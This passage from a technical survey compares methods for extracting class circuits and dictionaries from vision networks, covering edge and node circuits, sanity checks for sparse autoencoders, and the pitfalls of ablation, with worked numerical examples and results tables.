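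$$\beta \lVert \mu r \rVert^2 + \lVert r - \mu r \rVert^2$$

which balances removing the filter's output against preserving it. For any active filter, these two terms alone are smallest at $\mu = 1/(1+\beta)$, whatever the filter detects. The choice between filters must therefore come mainly from the remaining term, an ordinary classification loss on images of the class.

On ImageNet, accuracy for most classes was between 70 and 90 percent in the full networks and above 90 percent in the networks reduced for that class. This increase is a warning sign, because a faithful circuit would also reproduce the network's mistakes. Each reduced network was tested only on images of its own class, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can output its class regardless of the image.

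They therefore also joined four images of different classes into one picture and measured how many of the active locations lay on the right image. In VGG-16, this share rose from the eighth layer onwards and peaked in the last two. The selected filters therefore favour their class, but the test does not show that the reduced network would reject a picture without that class. The filters kept for different classes overlapped by more than about 90 percent in the first seven layers and less in later layers. Filters overlapped slightly more for pairs of classes that the network confused than for other pairs (79 versus 74 percent).

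### Vi-CD: cutting edges one at a time

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extends edge circuits from language models to vision transformers. Its method, Vi-CD, needs pairs of images that differ only in the object. For each class, it pairs each of 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly with a copy in which a segmentation model has cut out the object and another model has filled the gap with plausible background.

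The next step is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of the network with those from another. Vi-CD runs the network on both images and records every component's output. Let $r_u(x)$ be the output of component $u$ on the original photograph and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its output on the painted-out copy. The patched input to a later component $v$ is

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

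where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. At the start, the circuit contains every edge. Vi-CD then cuts one edge, checks a score based on the logit of the target class, and leaves the edge out for good if the score has barely changed. It repeats this for the other edges, each time starting from the circuit as it then stands.

To limit the number of edges, all the heads in a layer share one input, so an edge can lead into the layer's attention as a whole but not into a particular head. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, then has about 2,000 edges.

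Suppose that three components feed directly into the score for zebra. They add 3, 1 and 2 on the original photograph, and 0.5, 1 and 1.9 on the painted-out copy. Cutting an edge replaces its original value with the one from the painted-out copy. Cutting the first edge therefore lowers the score by 2.5, while cutting the second has no effect and cutting the third lowers it by 0.1. If the method allows a change of up to 0.2, it keeps only the first edge. The score then falls only from 6 to 5.9, but 2.9 of the remaining 5.9 comes from the two edges outside the circuit.

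So the circuit carries the difference that the object makes when the rest of the photograph stays the same, and does not produce the decision on its own. Żukowska and colleagues consider it an advantage that edges carrying only background drop out. But an engineer can't use such a circuit to find out whether the network recognises zebras by their stripes or by the grass, because the grass is in both images.

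On ViT-B, the circuits kept nearly full accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the edges. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. That method estimates the effect of cutting each edge from gradients averaged over several steps, which is faster than testing every cut. A simpler gradient method was barely better than removing edges at random. The circuits had a similar advantage in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

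These accuracies come only from images of the target class, all of which the full network classified correctly. The painted-out copies make the test stricter than it was for the early methods. If the circuit were empty, the network would give the same answer as it does for the copy, which is presumably not "zebra" unless the background alone is enough. The test shows that the circuit carries enough evidence to identify a zebra when one is present. It does not show how the circuit would respond to a horse, so a circuit that carries evidence for any large animal might also pass.

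In a further experiment, Żukowska and colleagues combined the circuits of two classes and report that the combined circuit could tell images of the two apart without any training. This makes it less likely that the circuits simply push towards their own class, but the experiment tests pairs of circuits rather than single ones, and only for the ten easily distinguished classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The main results may also rest on few classes. Żukowska and colleagues mention circuits for every ImageNet class but list pruning thresholds for only 20, including zebra.

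Related classes had more similar circuits. To compare two circuits, Żukowska and colleagues divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that occur in either. By this measure, the Pembroke corgi circuit was more similar to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to the circuits for revolvers or fish, and the revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles. Circuits for the same class varied somewhat between runs, but the edges that appeared in every run showed the same pattern, with dog breeds sharing many of them.

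However, two classes can share an edge without sharing a feature, because an edge carries a whole vector for every token. The same edge could carry information about stripes for one class and a mane for another, in different directions of the vector space. When the researchers searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, most of the edges they found also occurred in the single-class circuits of both. An edge circuit shows where information about a class travels, but identifying that information requires a probe or a dictionary.

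The circuits can also guide interventions. Misleading text written across an image can cause OpenCLIP to misclassify it. Damping a circuit for such text cut the share of images misclassified this way from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent.

### Learning a mask over the nodes

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, extracted node circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from DeiT-III, another 12-layer vision transformer. Most nodes are single activations, such as one unit of an MLP block, but the query, key and value vectors that a head uses to compute attention each count as one node. This gives 6,180 nodes per layer and 74,160 in total.

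Testing so many nodes one by one would take too long, so Zhang learned a number $m_i$ for each node and kept the nodes with $m_i > 0$. Every other node takes its average activation at the same token position. The loss for class $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x),\, y(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i), \qquad z^m = \Big[\max_{j \neq c} z^m_j,\; z^m_c\Big]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The first term compares the logit of the class with that of its strongest rival in the masked network. In the second term, $\sigma$ squeezes each $m_i$ into a number between 0 and 1, so the sum approximates a count of the nodes kept. The training images come half from the class and half from other classes.

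The target $y(x)$ is 1 if the full network assigns the image to the class, whether or not that is correct. Using the true labels would reward a circuit for correcting the network's mistakes, and choosing which nodes to keep can train a network to do new things. In one test, Zhang trained masks to make the network output the logit of one class for images of an unrelated class, as if labeling pizzas as zebras. With 19.0 percent of the nodes, the masked network did this with 92.9 percent accuracy on new images. The original network has no such rule, so deleting nodes created it. Masks could not be trained to fit random labels, which follow no rule. A class circuit trained on true labels may therefore describe an ability that the search for nodes added.

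LayerNorm causes another difficulty. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size before passing it to a component. Ablating nodes shrinks the variation in the vector, and LayerNorm then enlarges whatever remains. If the standard deviation falls from 4 to 1, for example, LayerNorm divides by 1 instead of 4, and the surviving activations become four times as strong as they should be. A few nodes can therefore have the effect of many. Zhang prevents this with a clamp that divides by either the current standard deviation or the full network's, whichever is larger. Without the clamp, the circuits agreed with the network considerably less. However, a clamped circuit cannot run alone, because it needs the full network's standard deviation at every LayerNorm.

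Zhang measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the network agree on whether the image belongs to the class, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both assign half the images to the class, $p_e$ is 0.5, and an agreement of 89 percent gives a kappa of 0.78. Because a less faithful circuit can be smaller, Zhang compares circuits from different networks only at matched fidelity. For each class, Zhang removes the lowest-ranked nodes from the more faithful circuits for as long as their fidelity stays at or above that of the least faithful one.

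### What the masks found

Before this trimming, the circuits agreed with their networks on 89.4 to 90.2 percent of the test images, depending on the network. Random circuits with the same number of nodes of each type reached at most 67.9 percent. Half of the test images came from other classes, so a circuit that always output "zebra" would have scored about 50 percent. The test was still fairly easy, because 50 images drawn from other classes would include few close relatives such as horses.

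After trimming, circuits in the original network contained 15.0 percent of the nodes on average, or about 11,000. Their average kappa was 0.69, which corresponds to roughly 85 percent agreement if the network assigns half the images to the class.

A common core of 2.66 percent of all nodes belonged to at least 90 of the 100 circuits, about 14 times the 0.19 percent expected for random circuits of the same sizes. This core is about a sixth the size of an average circuit. It grew to 11.9 percent of the nodes when Zhang required circuits to choose correctly among all 1,000 classes, presumably because each circuit then had to keep the nodes needed for every other class. Other settings also differed, and they may account for some of the increase.

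As in Vi-CD, circuits for classes in the same semantic group overlapped more than circuits for classes in different groups, but the average difference was only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups were broad, with zebras and killer whales both counted as mammals, which may be why the effect was much weaker than for two breeds of corgi.

The figure of 15.0 percent depends on the penalty $\lambda$. In 20 classes, circuit size fell from 20.6 to 7.5 percent as Zhang raised $\lambda$ fourfold. Trimming also leaves circuits larger than necessary. With twice the usual penalty, the search found circuits as faithful as the trimmed ones but with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes.

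### Restoring pruned weights

Agreement on test images shows that a circuit suffices under the conditions of the search. Zhang also tested the circuits under pruning, which sets a network's least important weights to zero and was not part of the search. Pruning 70 percent of DeiT-III's weights without retraining lowered its average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70 percent. If a circuit contains what the network needs to recognize a class, restoring the pruned weights inside it should recover accuracy on that class.

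For each class, Zhang restored some of the pruned weights that connect two nodes of the class's circuit. The restored weights made up about 4 percent of the weights in the transformer's layers. The table gives the share of the damage this undid, where damage is the drop in the log-probability of the correct class, summed over the 100 classes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical activation it acts on and removes the weights with the smallest products.

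| Restored weights | Wanda (%) | Magnitude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In the class's own circuit | 93 | 81 |
| In other classes' circuits, between random nodes, or outside the circuit but with similar pruning scores | At most 42 | At most 42 |
| Best class-specific ranking that needs no circuit | 65 | 66 |

The class's own circuit beat each of the controls in the second row for at least 98 of the 100 classes. The most damaged class was the American alligator, whose accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent and returned to 92 percent after the restoration. Restoring weights could also have raised the class's probability by making the network assign images of every kind to that class more often. Zhang checked this on other classes' images, where the share assigned to the class rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Some rankings based on gradients in the pruned network raised that share by 60 to 88 points.

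This is stronger evidence than the agreement rates that the network uses the circuit, because a circuit that the search had merely programmed into the masked network would not be expected to help a pruned one. The evidence supports the circuit as a whole, but not every node in it. The restored weights were a random sample from the circuit, so a good part of it could be superfluous without changing the result much.

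### Sparser weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang mainly wanted to know whether pruned networks make simpler decisions. The weights did become more orderly. Zhang clustered the units of each MLP block by their connections and found that the groups were more separate than in a network with shuffled weights. The difference rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 with 70 percent of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90 percent removed. Most of the increase came from which weights were removed rather than from the values of those that remained.

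Networks pruned with Wanda and then retrained to recover accuracy had circuits 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than the original network's, and their cores were no smaller. A circuit in a pruned network contains far fewer weights, but so does the rest of the network. Retraining an unpruned copy also enlarged the circuits, by 0.24 points, so pruning caused only part of the growth.

These differences are small enough that the extraction method can change their direction. Without the LayerNorm clamp, the pruned networks' circuits looked slightly smaller instead, though that difference could be due to chance. There is fairly strong evidence that pruning doesn't simplify the circuits much. Language models that are sparse from the beginning of training do have much smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that training can organise the computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights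 from an existing computation.

### Why the two sizes cannot be compared

The percentages for the two vision transformers, under 10 percent for one and 15 percent for the other, refer to different things, so they can't both be the share of the model that a class needs.

| | Żukowska and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Parts counted | Connections between components | Mostly single activations |
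| Parts in the network | About 2,000 | 74,160 |
| Replacement for ablated parts | Values from a copy with the object painted out | Average activations |
| Images used for testing | The target class only | Half from the target class, half from others |
| Criterion | Correct classification | Agreement with the network's own decisions |

A circuit with a tenth of ViT-B's edges has about 200 edges, which could still involve all 156 of the network's heads and MLP blocks. Conversely, a node circuit that keeps a few units in every MLP block could need nearly all the edges.

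The choice of replacement also affects what the circuit has to carry. The painted-out copy supplies the grass, the lighting and the general layout of the photograph, so the circuit has to carry only the zebra. Average activations supply none of the photograph's details, so the circuit has to carry everything the decision depends on, including the grass if the network uses it. When Zhang replaced ablated nodes with activations from another image instead of averages, circuits for 20 classes grew to 19.8 percent of the nodes. A circuit that must also reject other classes may need parts that a test on zebras alone would not require, such as the light unit in the toy layer.

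### Separate paths by design

Avranas and Kountouris (2022), in *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, assigned class circuits before training rather than searching for them. This approach extends the idea of class-specific filters from one layer to most of a network. ResNeXt is a convolutional network in which each block passes its input through parallel branches and adds the results to the input. In the coded version, each class has a codeword of ones and zeros that determines which branches it may use. The version for CIFAR-10 has ten branches per block. All classes share every branch in the early blocks, but each class uses five in the middle blocks and three in the last ones.

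For an image of a given class, training adds the loss

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( r E_n - w_n \right)^4$$

to each coded block. Here $w_n$ is the class's codeword entry for branch $n$, $r$ is the share of branches that each class uses, and $E_n$ is the strength of the branch's output (its mean square), rescaled to average 1 over all branches. With three of ten branches in use, the loss is zero when those three have a strength of 3.33 and the others are silent.

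Accuracy was slightly higher than with an ordinary ResNeXt, rising from 93.7 to 94.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 79.5 to 80.2 percent on ImageNet. The codewords did not depend on what the classes mean, so two kinds of dog would not be expected to share more branches than two unrelated classes. At least in the later blocks, accurate classification therefore does not require the overlap between related classes that Żukowska and colleagues found in ordinary transformers.

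Avranas and Kountouris then removed every branch that a class does not use, along with the final weights of all other classes. This left a detector for a single class with 27 to 38 percent of the original parameters, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, these detectors had a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 77 percent. The complete network, used as a detector through one logit at a time, had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 94 percent, so the two did about equally well overall.

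The same procedure failed on an ordinary ResNeXt, with a precision of 13 percent and a recall of 56 percent. A random image belongs to a given class 10 percent of the time, so these detectors were barely better than chance. However, the ordinary network was not trained with the codewords, so its branches don't correspond to them. If the procedure kept the branches assigned by the codewords, the comparison shows that the coded training worked, but not whether a search would have found good circuits in the ordinary network.

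The detectors' precision also depended on how each block combined its branches. When Avranas and Kountouris concatenated the branch outputs instead of adding them, precision fell below 20 percent, even though the loss still pushed the outputs of unused branches towards zero. A branch that outputs zero has no effect on a sum, but in a concatenated vector it keeps its own position, and the next block can use the zeros there as information about the class. Removing the unused branches then removes that information.

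## Tests of whether an extracted representation belongs to the network

The size of a class circuit depends on the method used to find it, and extracted directions, atoms and clusters may also partly reflect the method. Four tests help separate what a network contains from what a method adds: running the method on random weights, repeating it from a different random start, looking for other explanations that fit equally well, and applying it to cases where the right answer is known. Much of the published evidence concerns SAEs in language models, so the numbers may differ for image classifiers.

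### Random networks and random dictionaries

If a method finds equally convincing concepts in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, its results on a trained network are not evidence of what that network learned. Control tasks for probes use similar reasoning, as does the comparison with an untrained AlexNet, in which class capacity barely improves.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it from texts on which it fires, then use the description to tell correctly marked examples of its firing from wrongly marked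 ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that latents can be easy to describe because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a word like "lion". Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The interpretability score did not reflect this effect of training.

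Some experiments did find differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and another study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The random versions of their own smallest models also scored lower than the trained ones.

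Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained network unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents, fitted to one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is how accurately the best single latent detects a property such as the topic of a news story, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

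| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Atoms kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any property by chance. The editing test also trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so much of the score may come from the mask.

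No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three scores. Across several layers and designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baseline that did best at editing is also only partly random. Its atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but they could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a layer of 2,304 units, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint still allows substantial learning. The atoms fixed at random are a cleaner control, although even they were drawn to match the covariance of real activations.

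### Repeating the extraction with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them one-to-one across the two SAEs, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using atoms, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

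The two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their 32,768 latents, and the two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their 131,000. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs shared a larger fraction of their latents when they had smaller dictionaries, trained for longer, or used ReLU rather than top-k.

Many of the unshared latents were hard to describe, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that would appear in another.

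Two dictionaries can disagree even when both reconstruct the layer accurately. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes a zebra's heading on a circle, an SAE needs at least three atoms. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest atoms from the two runs have a cosine of 0.5, so under the rule above no atoms match. Yet both runs reconstruct every heading exactly, with at most two active latents, and their training loss is the same if all headings are equally common. The plane is a property of the network, but the atoms' positions within it are arbitrary and can change from one training run to the next.

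The same could happen with discrete concepts. One run might divide zebra photographs into heads and herds, and another into near and distant animals. But runs can also disagree because SAE training settled on a poor solution, and low agreement alone does not show which explanation is right.

One remedy, from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), is to require each atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. In practice, each atom is a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres, with small deviations allowed. On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a top-k SAE, and reconstruction was about equally good.

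Some of this gain may come from the atoms being more similar to one another. The archetypal dictionary had a stable rank of about 6, compared with about 142 for the top-k dictionary, and atoms that lie in few directions are easier to match. The published code also initializes the atoms at the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also compared the atoms with the final weight vector of each class, which the network certainly uses. In a ResNet-50 with the largest dictionary, the average alignment between a class's weights and the closest atom rose from 0.31 to 0.62. This is encouraging, but neural collapse would make class averages point along the class weights, so a dictionary built from averages would have an advantage on this test.

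Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, left Archetypal SAEs out of a comparison because they could not get them to work stably enough in their settings. Their alternative has no encoder and solves for the best sparse code separately for each input, both during and after training. It then recalculates the coefficients of the selected atoms without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small. It also penalises similar atoms that fire together.

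They ran each design with three seeds and matched the atoms one to one. They also tested how well the latents detect individual classes on ImageNet and five datasets of scenes, food, textures, objects and facial expressions. For each class, they used 50 training images to choose the one or five latents that best separated it from the rest. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.001 for a random one on ImageNet. The table shows results for CLIP with 12,288 atoms.

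| Design | Average cosine between seeds | Class detection, one latent | Class detection, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| iSAE, with signed latents | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sparse coding for each input | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Detection scores differ widely between datasets. The best latent of the top-k SAE averaged 0.69 on Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, but only 0.31 on ImageNet, which has many similar classes. With five latents in DINOv2, sparse coding detected classes slightly less well than most of the SAEs (0.50, compared with 0.53 for the top-k SAE), so its advantage is mainly reproducibility.

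The detection scores varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 even for designs whose atoms agreed poorly. Different dictionaries therefore isolated classes about equally well, as expected if several descriptions are valid. The dictionaries could also be equally flawed, because detection measures only whether a class can be decoded.

A cosine threshold can understate agreement. In Pythia-160M, a latent for the ends of sentences had a cosine of only 0.65 with its match in another run, but both responded to the same kind of text. Duplicates inflate measured agreement. Without the penalty on similar atoms, the new method's average cosine in CLIP was 0.85, but nearly half of the atoms were near-copies of others. Removing the near-copies lowered the average to 0.78.

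High agreement doesn't prove that a representation belongs to the network either. A method that simply returned the layer's individual units would produce the same result with every seed.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A method can give the same answer every time and still miss other answers that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) searched for these other answers in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

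They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 1.5. Both interpretations fit the activations perfectly, and each unit that allows such a choice multiplies the number of explanations for the whole circuit.

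Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A", which has different intermediate steps. They looked for groups of units that could represent an algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each candidate by copying its activations from one input's run into another's and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 arrangements that passed every time, including some for each algorithm. This is stronger evidence of ambiguity than the circuit count, because the test intervenes on the network.

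The median number of competing circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The explanations probably differ less than these counts suggest. The whole network presumably counts as one of the 85 circuits, and others may differ only by a harmless extra connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which rule out few explanations. An image classifier can be tested on far more varied inputs, but it has far more parts.

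Dictionaries have a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every zebra in the training photographs has both stripes and an upright mane, in fixed proportion, one atom for the combination reconstructs the activations just as well as two separate atoms. Photographs edited to remove only the mane could separate the two features.

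Whether competing explanations matter depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But suppose one zebra circuit carries information about stripes and another about grass, and both pass the tests on ordinary photographs. An engineer who trusted the wrong circuit would mispredict how the network responds to a zebra in a zoo. Zebras in zoos and grassland without zebras would therefore be useful test images.

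### Recovering a known structure

The most direct test is to apply an extraction method to a network whose true representation is known. In the toy layer that separates zebras, horses and buses, the weights show that the decision depends only on the animal unit minus the light unit. A probe can identify every zebra using only the no-zebra unit, but its direction then has a cosine of 0 with the true one. The difference of means is (1.5, 0, 0, −1) for the animal, light, constant and no-zebra units. Its cosine with the true direction is only 0.59 because it omits the light unit and includes the no-zebra unit, which does not affect the decision.

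Larger tests usually generate activation vectors from known features. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each vector, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

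When some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four explained 71 percent of the variance, and almost all the features they found were among the most common. This is a problem when looking for a single class, because if one image in a thousand shows a zebra, the features specific to zebras are among those an SAE is most likely to miss.

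The results depend heavily on the artificial data. Choi and colleagues tested 16 settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and four levels of imbalance between common and rare features. With equally common features, the average cosine between a top-k SAE's atoms and the true directions fell from 0.98 for the smallest feature set to 0.18 for the largest. Random directions would score about 0.14. Sparse coding for each input recovered the features almost perfectly in every setting, with an average cosine of at least 0.94 in the eight settings with fewer features.

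In this benchmark, runs with different seeds agreed more in the settings where they recovered the truth better (the correlation was 0.90 for the atoms and 0.99 for their amounts). Disagreement between seeds is therefore a sign of error when one correct dictionary exists. But the artificial vectors are sums of single directions, as SAEs assume, and contain no circles or other curved concepts. Sparse coding agreed less well between seeds in real layers, and Choi and colleagues suggest that concepts without a single direction may be one reason.

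Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested a real network on images with known structure, each a collage of four objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. They gave each dictionary as many atoms as there were objects in the set and measured how accurately the best latent for each object showed whether it was present. In DINOv2, top-k SAEs averaged 81 percent and archetypal SAEs 95 percent. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the 81 percent is weaker evidence than it seems.

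Benchmarks based on known image contents or artificial vectors can measure whether a method recovers the right information, but not whether a network uses it. Knowing what is in an image does not tell us how the network represents it, and artificial vectors involve no network. Networks trained with filters or branches assigned to specific classes would allow a test of both recovery and use. For example, a method for finding the zebra circuit should identify the branches assigned to zebras during training, and removing those branches should stop the network from recognising zebras.

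### Necessary and sufficient parts

In an ablation experiment, saying that a network uses a part can mean that the part is sufficient or that it is necessary. A part is sufficient if the network still recognises zebras when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating that part alone stops the network from recognising them. Circuit searches and insertion scores mainly test sufficiency, while deletion scores and the removal of single units test necessity.

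Part of a network can be sufficient for detecting a class without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose two units, A and B, both equal 1 on zebras and 0 on other images, and a later unit computes $\min(1, A + B)$. Either unit is sufficient for the later unit to detect zebras, but neither is necessary, because the later unit still outputs 1 when only one of them is removed. If the later unit instead computes $\max(0, A + B - 1)$, both units are necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing one unit at a time would therefore miss both units in the first network, and keeping only one at a time would miss both in the second.

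The original final layer in the experiment by Wong and colleagues shows this kind of redundancy, since it kept most of its accuracy with only the ten largest weights per class and also with only the remaining weights.

Ablation can also mislead by creating activations that no image produces. Suppose unit A equals 1 on zebras and 0 on horses, while unit B equals 0 on zebras and 1 on horses. A third unit computes $\max(0, 1 - A - B)$ and has a large weight for "bus". On every photograph of a zebra or a horse, A + B is 1, so the third unit outputs 0. Ablating A on a zebra photograph by setting it to 0 makes the third unit output 1, which raises the score for "bus".

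| Change made on a zebra photograph | A | B | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to its average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A copied from a horse photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B copied from a horse photograph | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the network outputs "bus" when A alone is set to zero or given its value from a horse photograph, the ablation has activated a connection that plays no part in recognising zebras or horses. Méloux and colleagues mention a debate over such "dormant pathways", which can make an intervention misrepresent the mechanism. Replacing A with a realistic value does not help, because the resulting combination of values still never occurs in normal operation. Copying both units together avoids the problem, but an engineer has to know that they belong together.

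Removing random parts of the same size and comparing the results is a partial control, because a network that breaks under almost any change will fail in both cases. Another check is to measure how far the altered activations are from those of real images. Restoring pruned weights in class circuits is useful partly because it tests a circuit under a change that the search did not include.

### What the usual evidence supports

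For each family of methods, the table lists the strongest claim that the usual evidence can support. A study can support a stronger claim by adding ablations.

| Family of methods | Usual evidence | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Accuracy on held-out images | Decodable |
| Class averages | Average activations, sometimes with an edit along them | Typical, or used if the edit changes the answer |
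| Capacity and other measures of shape | How easily flat boundaries separate the classes | Decodable |
| Selective units | Selectivity and the damage that ablation does to each class | Used, if ablating comparable units does less damage |
| Dictionaries for one class | Reconstruction, insertion and deletion | Used for the top-ranked atoms, typical for the rest |
| Sparse autoencoders | Firing rates and matches with labels | Typical or decodable |
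| Subspaces and blocks | Share of the class weights covered, or detection of classes | Used in the last hidden layer, decodable elsewhere |
| Clusters and hierarchies | Agreement with labels or with the network's answers | Decodable |
| Circuits | The network's answers with everything else ablated | Used, in the sense of sufficient |
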